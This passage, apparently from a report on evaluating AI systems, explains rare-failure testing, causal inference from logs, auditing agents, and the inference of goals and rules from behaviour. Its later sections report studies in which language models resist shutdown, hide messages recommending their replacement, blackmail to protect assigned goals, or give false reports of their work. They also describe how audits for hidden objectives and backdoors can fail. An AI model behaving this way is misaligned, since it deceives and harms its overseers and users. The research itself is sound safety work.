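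The second tester has to know that sharp bends are the problem. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, found a way to learn this even when the finished system almost never fails. Systems that learn by trial and error fail often early in training. For each attempt, the researchers recorded the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and whether the system failed. They then trained a small network on these records to predict the chance of failure from any starting situation. To choose a test, they drew thousands of starting situations at random and ran the system only on the one with the highest predicted risk.

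They tried this on simulated cars, which failed by hitting a wall, and on a simulated human body, which failed by falling over. They tested five trained agents of each kind and counted the episodes, or attempts, needed on average to find one failure:

| | Random testing (median agent) | Directed testing (median agent) |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanoid** | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| **Driving** | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |

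Training the humanoid took just under 300,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, so a random test as long as training could have found none. Directed testing took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

The method depends on the weaker versions failing in ways related to those of the final one. The predictor only has to rank starting situations by risk, so it still works if it makes every risk ten times too high. But if the final system has lost its early faults and gained a new one, the predictor will direct the tester to the wrong situations. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the exact situations that had caused failures in training. For one humanoid agent this found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those situations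 while still failing in others.

An outside tester seldom has a record of a model's failures during training. Access to checkpoints, like the access OpenAI gave METR, would partly make up for this, since a tester could run the early ones and see where they fail.

### Getting back to the true failure rate

Deliberately hard tests make a system look worse than it is in use. Suppose the car's tester runs it 500 times on sharp bends and 500 times on gentle roads, and sees ten crashes, all on bends. That is a crash rate of 1%, fifty times the true rate.

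Importance weighting corrects this. Each run gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) is the probability that the tester chose it. A sharp bend has the weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a gentle road has the weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The tester adds up the weights of the runs that crashed and divides by the total number of runs. Ten crashes on sharp bends have a combined weight of 0.2, so the estimated crash rate is 0.2/1,000 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, a tester who picked 1,000 runs at random from real use would have an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

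This estimate is right on average, but it can be badly wrong in a single test if the tester has misjudged where the failures are. By the rule of three, five hundred clean runs on gentle roads exclude only crash rates above 0.6% there. If the rate really were 0.6%, the car would be about thirty times as dangerous as the estimate suggests. A single crash there would have raised the estimate nearly elevenfold. Directed testing makes failures easier to find where the tester suspects them, but the rule of three still applies everywhere else.

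Uesato and colleagues worked out which mixture of tests gives the most precise estimate. The tester draws situations as they occur in real use and keeps each with a probability equal to the square root of its failure risk. A situation with a 4% risk has a 20% chance of being kept, and one with a 0.01% risk has a 1% chance. The second situation's risk is 400 times lower, but it is only 20 times less likely to be kept, so the test still includes some situations that seem safe.

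The researchers counted an estimate as good if it came within a factor of three of the true rate. Random testing needed 510,000 humanoid episodes to achieve this 95% of the time, and their method needed 15,000. For driving, the numbers were 11,000 and 750. These 34-fold and roughly 15-fold savings are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because a tester estimating the rate has to sample every kind of failure in proportion and can't just keep returning to the worst spot. The researchers suggest running random tests alongside their method, which at worst doubles the amount of testing and guards against a bad predictor.

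### Rare answers to a single prompt

A language model adds another source of chance, because it can answer the same prompt harmlessly 999,999 times and harmfully the next time. Estimating the rate of such rare answers by counting them is slow, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, treats ordinary sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

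Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, applied importance weighting to the answers themselves. They changed the weights of a copy of the model so that it produced the rare answer more often, sampled from the copy, and multiplied each result by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. If the original would write an answer once in ten million tries and the copy writes it once in ten, each appearance counts as one millionth. In the setting where results were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, including the computation needed to make the copy. The largest model tested had only about 2.6 billion weights, because checking the results on a bigger one would have taken too much computation.

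Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and, while it writes, shift more of the sampling to answers that look risky. Suppose the model has begun eight answers, each with a weight of 1/8, and one looks as if it may turn harmful. The program makes four copies of that beginning, each with a weight of 1/32. It replaces the other seven with four drawn from among them, each with a weight of 7/32, so the total is still 1. The model then continues all eight. For each risky copy that ends in a harmful answer, the program adds 1/32 to its estimate. The estimate is correct on average even if the program is poor at identifying risky beginnings, but identifying them well makes the estimate far more precise.

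Both methods depend on access that most outsiders lack. Yang and colleagues alter the weights, and Liu and colleagues use activations to judge which beginnings look risky. Both methods also estimate only how often the model gives a certain kind of answer to one prompt. To find the failure rate in use, a tester still has to know how often people send similar prompts.

### Forecasting from near misses

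Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied what a tester can predict from many different queries when none has yet produced a failure. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this by sending the query hundreds of times and counting the failures or, with grey-box access, by reading off the probability of a particular harmful answer. Two queries that both produced a refusal may have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and this difference makes forecasting possible.

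The more queries people send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth often follows a regular pattern. Write the highest elicitation probability as 10⁻ᵏ. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then reduces k by about the same proportion. In this invented example, k falls by a third each time:

| Number of queries | k | Highest elicitation probability |
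|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

They took logarithms twice, fitted a straight line to the ten highest values in the test, and extended it to make the forecast. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives reasons to expect such a line. Because the forecast uses only ten points, it is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test.

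In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, meant to extract instructions for making it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error, and it happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

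A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three is less informative. After 900 clean answers, it would exclude only failure rates above 1 in 300 and would give no forecast for the next 90,000. Jones and colleagues also point out that risk can build up even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

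Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could compute it quickly. In a smaller test, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The test queries and the later ones always came from the same source, so the forecasts don't cover an attacker who invents a new technique. The forecasts also extended to only three orders of magnitude more queries than the test used, and forecasting for a popular chatbot would require several more orders of magnitude.

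### Models that search for other models' failures

So far the tester has had to say in advance what counts as a failure, such as a fall, a crash or a certain sentence. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to look for failures that nobody specified. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method in which one model invents tasks, another attempts them, and a program or a model marks the results. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct new tasks at about ten cents each. People judged 92.2% of the tasks valid. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. The automatic marking was slightly too generous, so it would have missed some failures. About a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new at the end, which suggests the search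 was far from complete.

Another program, described in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025), starts with mathematics divided by a model into 78 skills. It tests a few, predicts the scores on the rest, and then tests a skill whose score is still uncertain. The predictions assume that a model performs similarly on similar skills. This assumption is reasonable for algebra but less so for safety, because a model may refuse a hundred dangerous requests and comply with one that looks almost the same.

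Researchers measure how much such searches miss by planting faults and seeing whether the searcher finds them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents tested this way in 2025. The first investigated a model with a hidden objective, which a human team without access to the model's weights or training data had earlier failed to find. The agent had tools for examining both, and found the objective in 13% of single attempts. It tended to fix on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, although the company had also used this model while developing the agent. The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher named, and 88% of its attempts could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of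 10 planted behaviours, but active searching, like reading logs, produces false alarms, so people had to read the many transcripts it marked as suspicious.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using the 56 models with planted behaviours described earlier. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which gave the target model varied openings to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The gain came mostly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was modest on models trained on example conversations, and largely disappeared when their makers had also trained them more thoroughly not to confess.

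These success rates help testers interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and the best search would find it 58% of the time. If all ten of the search's guesses prove wrong when checked, the chance falls only to 0.21/(0.21 + 0.5), or about 30%. The real figure could be higher, because developers don't know whether natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and a hidden trigger can make the search fail altogether.

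Running several different searches helps. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, expands short scenario descriptions into long conversations with the model under test. When the *AuditBench* agent received summaries of these conversations as well as chat access, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but it identified models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone.

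Outsiders can run Petri, an AI test tool, on any model they can query. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the tool's results as neutral. Mitchell (2026) reported the move in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, and wrote that Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Petri's scores are not failure rates, however. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 scenarios, each run twice per model, and warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. How often a behaviour appears depends on how many of the scenarios invite it, which is largely arbitrary. Importance weighting could correct for this only if the tester knew p(x), the frequency of each scenario in real use. Suppose Petri finds that a model lies about its work in 1 in 5 conversations where a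 tool has failed. If the developer's log shows that tools fail this way in 1 in 50,000 conversations, the model lies for this reason in about 1 in 250,000. An outsider who has Petri but no log can calculate the 1 in 5 rate, but not how often the model lies for this reason in real use.

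## Can logs show why a system behaves as it does?

Logs may show that a model lies about its work in one in five conversations where a tool has failed, though the failures may or may not cause the lies. If they do, the developer should make the tools more reliable. But tools may fail mostly during long tasks, and the model may lie because the tasks are long. In that case, more reliable tools would not make the lies less common.

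### Observing a failed tool and causing one

Suppose a log covers 2,000 tasks. The model gives a false report on 30% of long tasks and 5% of short ones, and tool failures make no difference to this. They just happen more often in long tasks:

| | Long tasks | Short tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool failed** | 240 false reports in 800 | 10 in 200 | 250 in 1,000 (25%) |
| **No tool failed** | 60 in 200 | 40 in 800 | 100 in 1,000 (10%) |

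False reports are two and a half times as common after a tool failure, but the failures do not cause any of them. Task length influences both. Such a factor is called a confounder, and it can make two things look causally linked even when neither causes the other.

Statisticians write the first figure as P(false report | tool failed) = 0.25, the probability of a false report among tasks in which a tool failed. P(false report | do(tool failed)) is the probability of a false report when somebody deliberately breaks a tool, regardless of the task's length. The "do" marks an intervention, which sets one feature of the situation independently of the others. Since half of all tasks are long, this probability is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175. It is also 0.175 when somebody keeps the tools working, so tool failures do not make false reports more likely.

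Nobody had to break a tool to find this out. The analyst took the rate of false reports for each task length and weighted it by how common that length is overall. This is the adjustment formula, in which X is the suspected cause, Y the result and z each value of the confounder:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z), summed over z

The ordinary figure of 0.25 uses the same rates but weights them by the shares of long and short tasks among tasks where a tool failed: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05.

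### A maze in which the log can't help

The formula needs data for every combination of X and z, but sometimes one never occurs. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), a DeepMind technical report, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues put two simulated agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the left or right end. The floor was sand whenever the pill was on the left and grass whenever it was on the right. Agent A had trained only in mazes like these, while Agent B had trained with all four combinations of floor and pill position.

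In the matched mazes, the agents looked equally good. The researchers then picked a matched maze at random and decided by chance whether to move the pill to the other end. In separate runs, they set the floor by hand.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the tester sets the pill's position to left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
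| Goes to the end that usually matches the floor, when the tester sets the floor | 0.987 to 0.996 | 0.497 to 0.515 |

Agent A follows the floor. When the tester sets the pill's position, the floor matches it only about half the time, and in the other mazes A walks away from the pill. (The paper's text and its results table disagree about which floor went with which end, but the argument is the same either way.)

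An analyst with only the log of matched mazes might try the adjustment formula, with the floor as the confounder:

P(goes left | do(pill left)) = P(goes left | sand, pill left) × P(sand) + P(goes left | grass, pill left) × P(grass)

If the two floors are equally common, the first half is 0.996 × 0.5 = 0.498. The second half depends on how the agent behaves on grass with the pill on the left, and the log contains no such maze. That missing probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer could be anything from 0.498 to 0.998, and more matched mazes would not narrow this range. Agent A's true figure is near the bottom of the range and agent B's is near the top.

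Moving the pill showed that A was not following it, but not what A was following instead, which Déletang and colleagues warn can be much harder to find out. They knew to test the floor because they had designed the maze. An analyst studying a commercial chatbot would have thousands of possible cues to consider.

### When a log is enough

Passive analysis can establish a cause if two conditions hold. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among cases with the same recorded features, nothing else influences both the suspected cause and the result. The tool example would fail this condition if the log did not record task length. *Overlap* means that, for every combination of the recorded features z, the suspected cause is sometimes present and sometimes absent. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) states this as 0 < e(z) < 1, where e(z) is the probability that the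 cause is present given z. The tool example meets this condition, because tools failed in 80% of long tasks and 20% of short ones. The maze fails it, because the probability that the pill is on the left is 1 on sand and 0 on grass.

An analyst can check overlap for recorded features by counting, but can't do the same for unconfoundedness. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) calls it fundamentally untestable, so researchers usually examine how far an unrecorded factor could change their result. When overlap fails for only part of the data, they can drop that part. For example, if a tool failed in every task longer than ten hours, the analyst could leave those tasks out and get a sound answer for the rest, but it might not hold for the longest tasks, which may matter most. Keeping them in would require assumptions about how they resemble the others.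 Without such assumptions, according to *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025), there are always cases in which data that lack overlap can't determine the effect.

As long as a language model's weights and settings stay the same, its answer depends only on the text it receives and on chance, so a log that stores the entire input leaves no room for a hidden confounder. But two long conversations are hardly ever identical except for one feature, so an analyst who holds the whole input fixed has nothing to compare. Holding only task length fixed allows plenty of comparisons, but any of them may be misleading. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) notes that real agent traces almost never contain pairs that differ in only one feature. The study instead gave an agent the same one-line instruction in two versions of a small workspace, one of which made the instruction ambiguous, and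 its software blocked the pair from running if the prompts differed in anything else.

The bank's log could not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, an old system's log cannot show the results of actions that only a new system takes. Importance weighting can adjust the log for actions that the new system takes more or less often than the old one. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) shows that this method fails for actions that the old system had no chance of choosing, because it would have to divide by zero. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) describes how real systems often have such gaps, for example because they always choose the same action in the same situation.

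If a developer assigns two system prompts to users at random, similar groups of users receive each prompt, so an analyst can later conclude from the logs that the prompt caused any clear difference between the groups. The analyst doesn't need to send any queries because the developer has already run the experiment. An outsider who wants to know why a product behaves as it does should therefore ask for records of such trials before asking for a larger sample of ordinary use.

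### Memory, imitation and what might have happened

Déletang and colleagues tested other explanations in the same way. In one maze, a tile of grass or sand at the start of a wide corridor showed an agent whether to turn left or right at the far end. The agent could see only one tile around itself, so the cue was out of sight by the time it had to turn. Two agents, one with an internal memory and one without, both nearly always turned correctly. The probability was 0.996 for the agent with memory and 0.977 to 0.990 for the agent without.

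The agent without memory walked along the wall on the side where the reward would be, then used the wall to work out where to turn. After each agent had taken three steps, the researchers pushed it across to the opposite wall. The agent with memory went back and still succeeded with a probability of 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell to 0.107 after a grass cue and 0.004 after a sand cue. A coding agent could depend on its surroundings in a similar way, by leaving half-finished files in a folder to mark its place, and would stop working well if somebody tidied the folder.

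In another test, a red agent and a blue agent stood in a corridor and stepped left or right at the same moment. One was the leader and chose at random. The other tried to copy it but sometimes moved at random. They usually stepped the same way, which is equally likely whichever of them leads. An analyst who began 50% confident that blue was the leader was therefore still 50% confident after watching a step.

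The researchers then forced the red agent to step left. If blue leads, it ignores the push and goes left half the time. If blue imitates red, it goes left about nine times in ten, judging by the published results. If blue goes right, the probability that it leads rises to about 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If blue goes left, the probability falls to about 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. Déletang and colleagues report 0.823 and 0.361. If blue went the same way as red in all ten of ten pushes, the probability that it leads would be about 0.3%.

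Real logs usually record which agent acted first, which helps in working out whether one influenced another. But two agents may act one after the other only because both read the same post on a message board, and an analyst who relied on the timestamps could easily conclude that the first had influenced the second.

Sometimes nobody can intervene on a system any more, as with the model that OpenAI encrypted after the attack on Hugging Face. Déletang and colleagues also considered a case like this. They observed an unknown agent once, taking a red pill in a room behind one gate, and asked what it would have done if the other gate had been open. They trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, and compared the unknown agent with both. They put the probability that it would have taken the red pill again at 0.992, assuming that it was one of these two kinds of agent.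 They accept that such questions have no meaningful answer without a suitable group of comparable agents.

All these worlds are small simulations, with a few objects and agents that can do little except move. The researchers could also restart a run and change a single detail. In principle the reasoning carries over to larger systems, but the experiments don't show how well it works on a language model that reads long documents.

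### Changing one thing at a time for language models

An analyst who found that an AI shopping agent usually bought highly rated products couldn't tell from its purchases whether it responded to the ratings, the prices or the position on the page, because these tend to go together. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers built a mock shop that displayed eight products in random order. They randomly attached labels such as "Sponsored" and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. With 500 random versions of each product category, they could measure the effect of each feature separately.

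*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) removed the differences between products one at a time. A higher rating made 14 of 17 models between 30 and 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. When the ratings matched, price mattered much more and sometimes almost decided the choice. When the prices matched as well, the price effect largely disappeared, so the agents had been responding to price itself rather than to something that usually accompanies it. In the study's baseline condition for people, a better rating shifted choices by only 5 percentage points and price by 9.4, while some effects on agents exceeded 90 points.

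The same approach can separate explanations for more worrying behaviour. A model that resists being shut down in a test may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the test's designers may have found a way to talk it into almost anything. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high rate of resistance fits both explanations, and that varying whether the model is under threat helps to tell them apart. In one such experiment, from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over its task.

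Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used the method to test 23 language models in 11 invented workplaces, each offering a chance to do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide a recommendation to stop using the assistant. The researchers independently varied 12 features of these situations, including threats to the AI, conflicts between its goal and its employer's, and the date, and collected 628,653 runs.

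They measured how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and 33% to 50%. A stated goal, a conflict of goals, a warning against misbehaving, and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. Of the clear effects of a stated goal or a conflict of goals, 92% were increases in misbehaviour.

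The models misbehaved about as often whether or not the misbehaviour would achieve anything. This is some evidence that they weren't mainly weighing consequences, although they may have missed this detail, which the scenarios mentioned only subtly. Other effects depended on which company had built the model. Adding irrelevant material to the scenario increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and hardly affected Google's. A cause established for one company's model may therefore not apply to another's.

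The researchers' first scenarios produced almost no misbehaviour, so they had to adjust them to provoke it. The effects may therefore differ in ordinary use. The latest models they tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. The study still provides much better evidence about causes than a list of rates from scenarios that differ in many ways at once.

Low rates need explaining too. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, that had to choose between doing harm and losing a goal. They split the rate of harmful action into two parts:

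P(harmful action) = P(the model makes the choice at all) × P(it chooses harm, given that it chooses)

Suppose that in 100 runs a model blackmails someone in 4, refuses in 6, and never reaches a decision in the other 90. The harmful rate is 4%, but the model chose harm in 40% of the runs where it decided. In the simulated workplaces that Jaipersaud and Creager built, low rates mostly came from runs that never reached a decision. The harmful rate fell as the model had to discover more for itself before facing the choice. A company that took such a low rate as evidence of restraint could see more harm from a more capable model, which might find all the relevant emails and reach the decision more often.

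They also varied the goal and the harm separately. First they asked the model to compare goals by importance and harms by severity. In the simplest version of the test, a formula that added the two ratings explained more than half of the variation in the model's choices, including choices the researchers had not used to fit it. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important, and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe.

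Logs can also show a model's written reasoning alongside its actions, but that reasoning may not have produced them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning and inserted text favouring the action it ranked second. The insertion switched the agent's choice every time when its preference for the action it eventually took was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that preference was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the interruption alone could not explain the effect. For these agents, the reasoning influenced the action, but less so once the agent had nearly settled on one. An outsider can repeat this test only if the developer lets testers edit the model's reasoning partway through.

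### Goals that fit the same behaviour

A tester may know exactly which change makes a model misbehave and still not know what goal the misbehaviour serves. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a goal conflict to one scenario, several recent Claude models stopped sending an urgent email that the user had requested. This could have been quiet sabotage, but the transcripts showed that the models often responded with clarifying questions instead, which may have been sensible in a tense situation.

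In the theory of learning agents, a reward function gives each situation a number for how good it is for the agent. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out these numbers from what the agent does. Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions fit an agent's behaviour equally well, even when the record is complete and the agent always acts in its own best interest.

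*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square called x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, somewhat less and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by building walls. If the walls put x 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y, it must value y.

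The choice also sets a lower limit on how much the agent values y relative to x. Suppose a reward loses a fifth of its value with each step of delay. An agent that prefers y at 4 steps to x at 11 must value y at more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the value of x. A maze in which the agent still prefers x would give an upper limit, and further mazes can bring the two limits closer together. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the world freely needs surprisingly few experiments, because each one can test many squares at once and halve the remaining uncertainty about all of them.

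They also tried the more realistic case in which the experimenter can only add or remove walls. In a grid of 100 squares, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen to be informative, the largest error fell to about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

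Even testing an agent in every possible maze would leave some ambiguity about what it values. Values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to exactly the same choices as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because only the unit and the starting point differ. This ambiguity is harmless. Experiments also can't rule out that the agent values nothing, since an agent with no preferences could do anything. A tester can reasonably ignore that possibility when the agent has walked to the same square in 25 different mazes.

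The serious difficulty is that Amin and Singh assume an agent that always chooses what is best for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and may do so badly. They ask how a machine could infer human goals, but their argument applies to any agent.

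Any reward function can be proved to fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An agent that keeps walking to x may want to reach x and be good at getting what it wants. It may instead hate x and always pick the worst option by its own standards. Or its planner may send it to x whatever its goals are. All three accounts predict the same route in every maze, so testing the agent in more mazes won't show which is right.

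Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity can't justify choosing the first account, though most people would choose it because it seems simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the agent. Turning a competent agent that wants x into a perverse one that hates x takes little more than two minus signs, one for the goals and one for the planner, so the second program is hardly longer than the first. Accounts like the third can even be shorter than a realistic description of a person's goals and biases, because they only have to reproduce the behaviour. The argument depends partly on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann make a good case that ordinary languages don't work that way.

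A tester who only wants to predict the present system can ignore this ambiguity, because all three accounts predict the same actions. But it matters when a developer improves the system's planning without changing its goals. An agent that wanted x would get better at reaching it, while one that hated x would start to avoid it. To rule out the second possibility, the tester has to assume something about how the agent reasons, for instance that its actions usually serve its goals. People routinely make such assumptions about one another, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this is how people agree on each other's motives. The assumption is less secure for a machine that acquired its habits very differently.

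Stronger assumptions give more definite answers. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolve the ambiguity for agents that balance reward against keeping some randomness in their choices. How often such an agent picks its second choice shows how strongly it prefers the first. The result depends on the assumption that the agent's randomness has this form.

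### Beliefs the record doesn't settle

Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the tester knows what an AI is trying to maximise, and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the conditions where it has worked so far. They then ask which decisions the tester can rule out after someone changes those conditions.

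Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of the patients it has seen, 40% had healthy blood pressure. In that group, everyone did well on A and half did well on B. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives all of them healthy blood pressure. Nobody has observed how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were healthy. They may differ from the first group in ways the record doesn't show, such as fitness.

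Therefore, anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients might do well on treatment A, and anywhere from 20% to 80% on treatment B. A could be better by as much as 80 percentage points, or B by as much as 40. The AI's expectations could lie anywhere in this range and still fit every observation, so the tester can't predict which treatment it will choose.

The gap in the data is like the missing maze with grass and the pill on the left, and it closes in the same way. If 95% of past patients had had healthy blood pressure and the success rates were the same, at least 95% of the new patients would do well on A and at most 52.5% on B. A tester could then be sure, without running any test, that the AI would not choose B. Logs are good evidence about new conditions that closely resemble common old ones.

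Bellot and colleagues prove that other gaps remain however long the record is. If the AI learns only that something about its patients has changed, but not how, the tester can't rule out any decision it might make. They also show that behaviour can't establish whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, meaning that it would expect the same result for a person had they belonged to a different group. A regulator can still measure how the decisions affect real groups, which is usually more pressing.

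Logs are more informative when they include settings in which someone has fixed some of the variables by hand. Such experiments narrow the range of beliefs the AI could hold, even when none of them matches the new conditions exactly. A hospital that had tried the blood pressure drug on its own, or together with a change of diet, could better predict what the AI would prescribe.

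## Can a system's rules be reconstructed from recorded traces?

A tester who can't establish what a system wants or believes may still be able to write down the rules its behaviour follows. A loan program might approve every applicant above a certain score, and a delivery robot might load a package only when its truck is alongside. Someone who chooses which examples to test can often recover such rules from far fewer examples than someone who reads a log. For the simplest rules, the difference can be calculated in a line or two of arithmetic.

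### Finding a cut-off

A loan program might score applicants between 0 and 1 and approve everyone above a secret cut-off. A tester wants to narrow the cut-off to a range 0.001 wide.

A log shows only that the cut-off lies between the highest score the program rejected and the lowest score it approved. If the log holds n applicants with scores spread evenly at random, the nearest scores above and below the cut-off are each about 1/n away on average. The range between them is therefore about 2/n wide, so the tester needs about 2,000 applicants to narrow it to 0.001.

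A tester who can submit invented applicants first tries a score of 0.5. If the program rejects that applicant, the cut-off must be higher, so the tester tries 0.75 next. Each query halves the range of possible cut-offs, and after ten it is 1/1,024 wide, just under 0.001. Ten more queries would narrow it to less than a millionth, while a log would need about two million applicants to do the same.

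Anyone who has a very large log gains little from choosing test inputs. Ten million past applicants would locate the cut-off to within about 0.0000002, which is more precise than a bank or its regulator could need. A small log can also locate the cut-off precisely if many of its applicants happen to have scores near it.

Unreliable answers reduce the advantage. If the program makes a random mistake one time in ten, a mistake at the first step leaves the tester searching the wrong half from then on. The tester can send each query seven times and use the majority answer, which gets all ten steps right about 97% of the time. That takes 70 queries, still far fewer than 2,000.

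The advantage of choosing queries mostly disappears when each answer doesn't help the tester decide where to look next. Suppose the program approves everyone except applicants whose scores fall in a secret band 0.001 wide. An approval at 0.5 shows that the band isn't there, but not whether it is higher or lower. The tester may need 1,000 evenly spaced queries to find the band, while a log of 1,000 random applicants would have a 63% chance of including a score in it. A backdoor is similar, but it usually occupies a much smaller part of a much larger range of inputs.

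### Systems that remember

The loan program treats every applicant separately, but many systems respond differently depending on what has already happened. Computer scientists often describe such a system as an automaton, which has a limited number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another and may produce an output.

A lamp with one button starts on. The first press turns it off, the second turns it on again, and every later press leaves it on, so the lamp has three states. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (Zetzsche, 2023) uses an abstract version of this example. If nobody has ever pressed the button more than twice, the log shows only "on, off, on", and most readers would conclude that this is an ordinary lamp, which needs only two states because every press switches it on or off.

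Analysts usually look for the smallest automaton that fits the log, because one with a separate state for every moment in the log would also fit but would predict nothing about new sequences. As with the lamp, the smallest automaton may still be the wrong one.

Finding the smallest automaton can also be extremely hard. The log doesn't label the states, so the analyst must work out which moments share a state. Twenty moments can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways. The choices also affect one another, because two moments can share a state only if the same inputs led to the same results afterwards. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that the problem is NP-complete, as *Active vs. Passive* (2022) recounts, so no known method solves every case without its running time growing explosively as the log gets longer.

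In practice, analysts use quicker methods that may get the answer wrong. *Human in the Loop* (2017) reports that state-merging programs have been very successful. These programs start with a separate state for every distinct opening sequence in the log, then merge states one pair at a time, undoing any merge that contradicts the log. When the log is sparse, few merges contradict it, so the program can easily combine states that are really different.

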